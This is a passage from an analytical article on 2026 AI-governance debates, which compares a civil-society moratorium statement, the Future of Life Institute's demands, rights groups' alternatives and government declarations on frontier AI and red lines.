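2. **Transparency.** Companies must disclose what they spend on AI development and on safety, as well as serious incidents, risks they have identified, failed tests and corrective action.
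3. **Due diligence.** Companies must find, prevent and deal with harm to human rights and the environment throughout the supply chain. Companies and their executives would face civil and criminal liability.
4. **Prohibited capabilities.** Governments must ban systems whose capabilities cannot be reliably controlled, including self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it.
5. **Critical sectors.** Strict controls must apply to AI in areas such as health and finance.

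The first condition would settle the dispute over the EU's Code in the rights groups' favour, because an assessor would have to test every advanced model against human-rights standards, whether or not the developer considered discrimination a systemic risk. The fourth condition is probably the catastrophic-risk camp's most urgent demand. The signatories do not rank the two. They mention experts' warnings of an existential threat to humanity, then list fraud, surveillance, AI weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth as damage AI is already doing.

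#### Who organised and signed it?

Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, signed the statement with other members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts the number of signatories at more than 60. The Centre, which monitors how companies treat human rights, also ran an opinion article on 30 September titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, a headline that a catastrophic-risk nonprofit could also have used. The Centre publicised the statement but may not have organised it, and it remains unclear who led the effort.

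Probably no prominent catastrophic-risk nonprofit signed. The signatories say they work on digital and labour rights, civil liberties, racial and gender equality, education, the environment and corporate accountability. They don't mention AI safety, which would be odd if the Future of Life Institute or CeSIA had joined. A list of names would be stronger evidence, though, and a smaller safety group may have signed.

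#### How close is it to what catastrophic-risk nonprofits want?

The demands of the Future of Life Institute were very similar. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published five days earlier, set out what the institute's president thought every country should do at once:

- license AI companies only if they can guarantee that a system is controllable and safe, both before they develop it and before they release it;
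- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant;
- halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement;
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the market.

The first three have close counterparts in the moratorium statement. The differences are mostly about scope. Aguirre would allow frontier AI under licence, whereas the moratorium's signatories would first stop all of it and allow it again later. Aguirre also did not ask for human-rights or environmental due diligence.

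There is no sign that the two sides coordinated these demands, but their agreement here is more substantial than on the Red Lines call because both specified the same legal tools. A single bill on licensing, executive liability and self-improvement could satisfy much of each list.

#### Problems with the text

The definition of frontier AI refers to "potential to cause severe or widespread harm" but sets no threshold. A regulator could read it to cover a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, or only one that could help to build a bioweapon. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation, so a company can work out in advance whether it is likely to be covered.

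The demands also differ on models already in use. Governments are to stop development, financing and sale, while companies are to stop deployment as well. Read literally, the demand on companies would require them to withdraw their current frontier models, which the government moratorium might not. This unresolved difference is large because more than a billion people use AI.

The moratorium also would not deal with every harm the signatories describe. Police could keep using older facial-recognition systems, because these are not frontier models. Rights groups would still need laws against particular uses, such as the bans they sought in the EU.

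### Why did other rights groups want something different?

The MAP-AI letter's supporters also worried about the speed of AI development, but they drew a different conclusion from it. They welcomed the warnings from company leaders and employees, and wanted these to "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to long-documented harms. Their examples included biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers, surveillance, environmental damage and military uses that break humanitarian law. They were making a mild form of the crowding-out charge about money and attention, since they warned of the danger without accusing anyone of causing it.

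They disagreed most clearly with other campaigners over legal form. They wanted "multiple, intersecting, and coherent initiatives" rather than a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. The UN's scientific panel and dialogue would build agreement on a basic set of issues grounded in human-rights law. AI summits, including the one in Geneva in 2027, would raise money and hold governments and companies to their promises. Companies would apply existing standards, such as the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

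Part of the reasoning is distrust of governments. To guard against both regulatory capture and "inappropriate government action", the letter's supporters wanted AI rules to be narrowly tailored and subject to due process, with people outside the companies closely involved. A global regulator that could inspect every large data centre would be powerful, and some of the states controlling it might use AI for surveillance themselves. Governments can also use an emergency as an excuse to skip public consultation, so the letter's supporters asked that urgency not stand in the way of inclusion.

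Governments weakened the Council of Europe's convention during negotiations and have been slow to ratify it, which supports the case against relying on a treaty. A comprehensive AI treaty among all UN members would be even harder to achieve.

The opposing argument is that if one country allows AI to improve itself beyond control, strict laws in every other country may not protect anyone. Several overlapping initiatives might produce good standards but still give nobody the authority to order a stop. This objection is persuasive for self-improvement but less so for hiring software, which each country can regulate within its borders. A narrow treaty on self-improvement could be one of MAP-AI's several initiatives, so the two positions are closer than they appear. MAP-AI had also backed the prohibitions that the five coalitions proposed in July.

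In November, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the MAP-AI letter with the company employees' statement and two other letters that asked for independent evaluation of AI models. All four responded to the pace of AI development and treated independent oversight as essential. They had few signatories in common, which Pielemeier saw as a sign of a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". He directs the Global Network Initiative, so he was assessing his own organisation's letter, and he did not compare it with the moratorium statement. His explanation still fits what happened that autumn, because groups that organise separately will produce separate texts even where they agree.

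#### Fight for the Future

The American digital-rights group Fight for the Future, which has run prominent campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, took a third position. In its *Statement* (2026), issued on 14 September, its director, Evan Greer, said that people could not trust the AI industry to regulate itself but should believe its leaders when they called their technology dangerous. Greer considered unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

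She asked the US Congress for strict regulation, but not a moratorium, to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent future harm. She also wanted lawmakers to avoid undermining open-source models or strengthening the largest companies.

Concern about open models could divide the rights camp from the catastrophic-risk camp and the moratorium's supporters more than a treaty does. If anyone can download a model, no regulator can recall it or be sure that its shutdown mechanism still works. A rule requiring such mechanisms may therefore favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, and these are mostly the large companies Greer distrusts. None of the five statements resolves this problem.

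### Have governments met the Red Lines deadline?

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments do not appear to have agreed on any red lines. The call's text asks for an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of the year. Governments have also not taken the more modest step Wang described, which was to pass a UN resolution or issue a joint ministerial statement by then to launch treaty negotiations.

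The closest they have come is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched it on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling". It calls for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

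Those thresholds resemble red lines, but crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a prohibition. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, were not among the countries that launched the call. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The organisers of the self-improvement statement welcomed the leaders' call but wanted negotiations to start immediately, "with independent scientists and civil society at the table".

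A smaller group went somewhat further on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive evaluation results. The framework will focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. These are close to the risks that the EU's Code makes it compulsory to address, but the declaration sets no red line for any of them.

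Four civil society organisations signed in Paris. Three work on AI safety: AI Safety Connect, SaferAI and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded. The fourth, Ifri, is a French foreign-policy think tank. No rights group signed, which fits the crowding-out charge better than most of the evidence from 2026, because AI safety organisations took most of the very few civil society places. But the organisers may not have invited rights groups, or the groups may have declined to sign alongside the companies. The declaration is still open to new endorsements.

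The two camps may be more likely to agree on a red line for autonomous weapons. In September the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN's human-rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement at a weapons conference in November. The June statement on warfare was broader, also covering software that only recommends targets and leaves the final decision to an officer.
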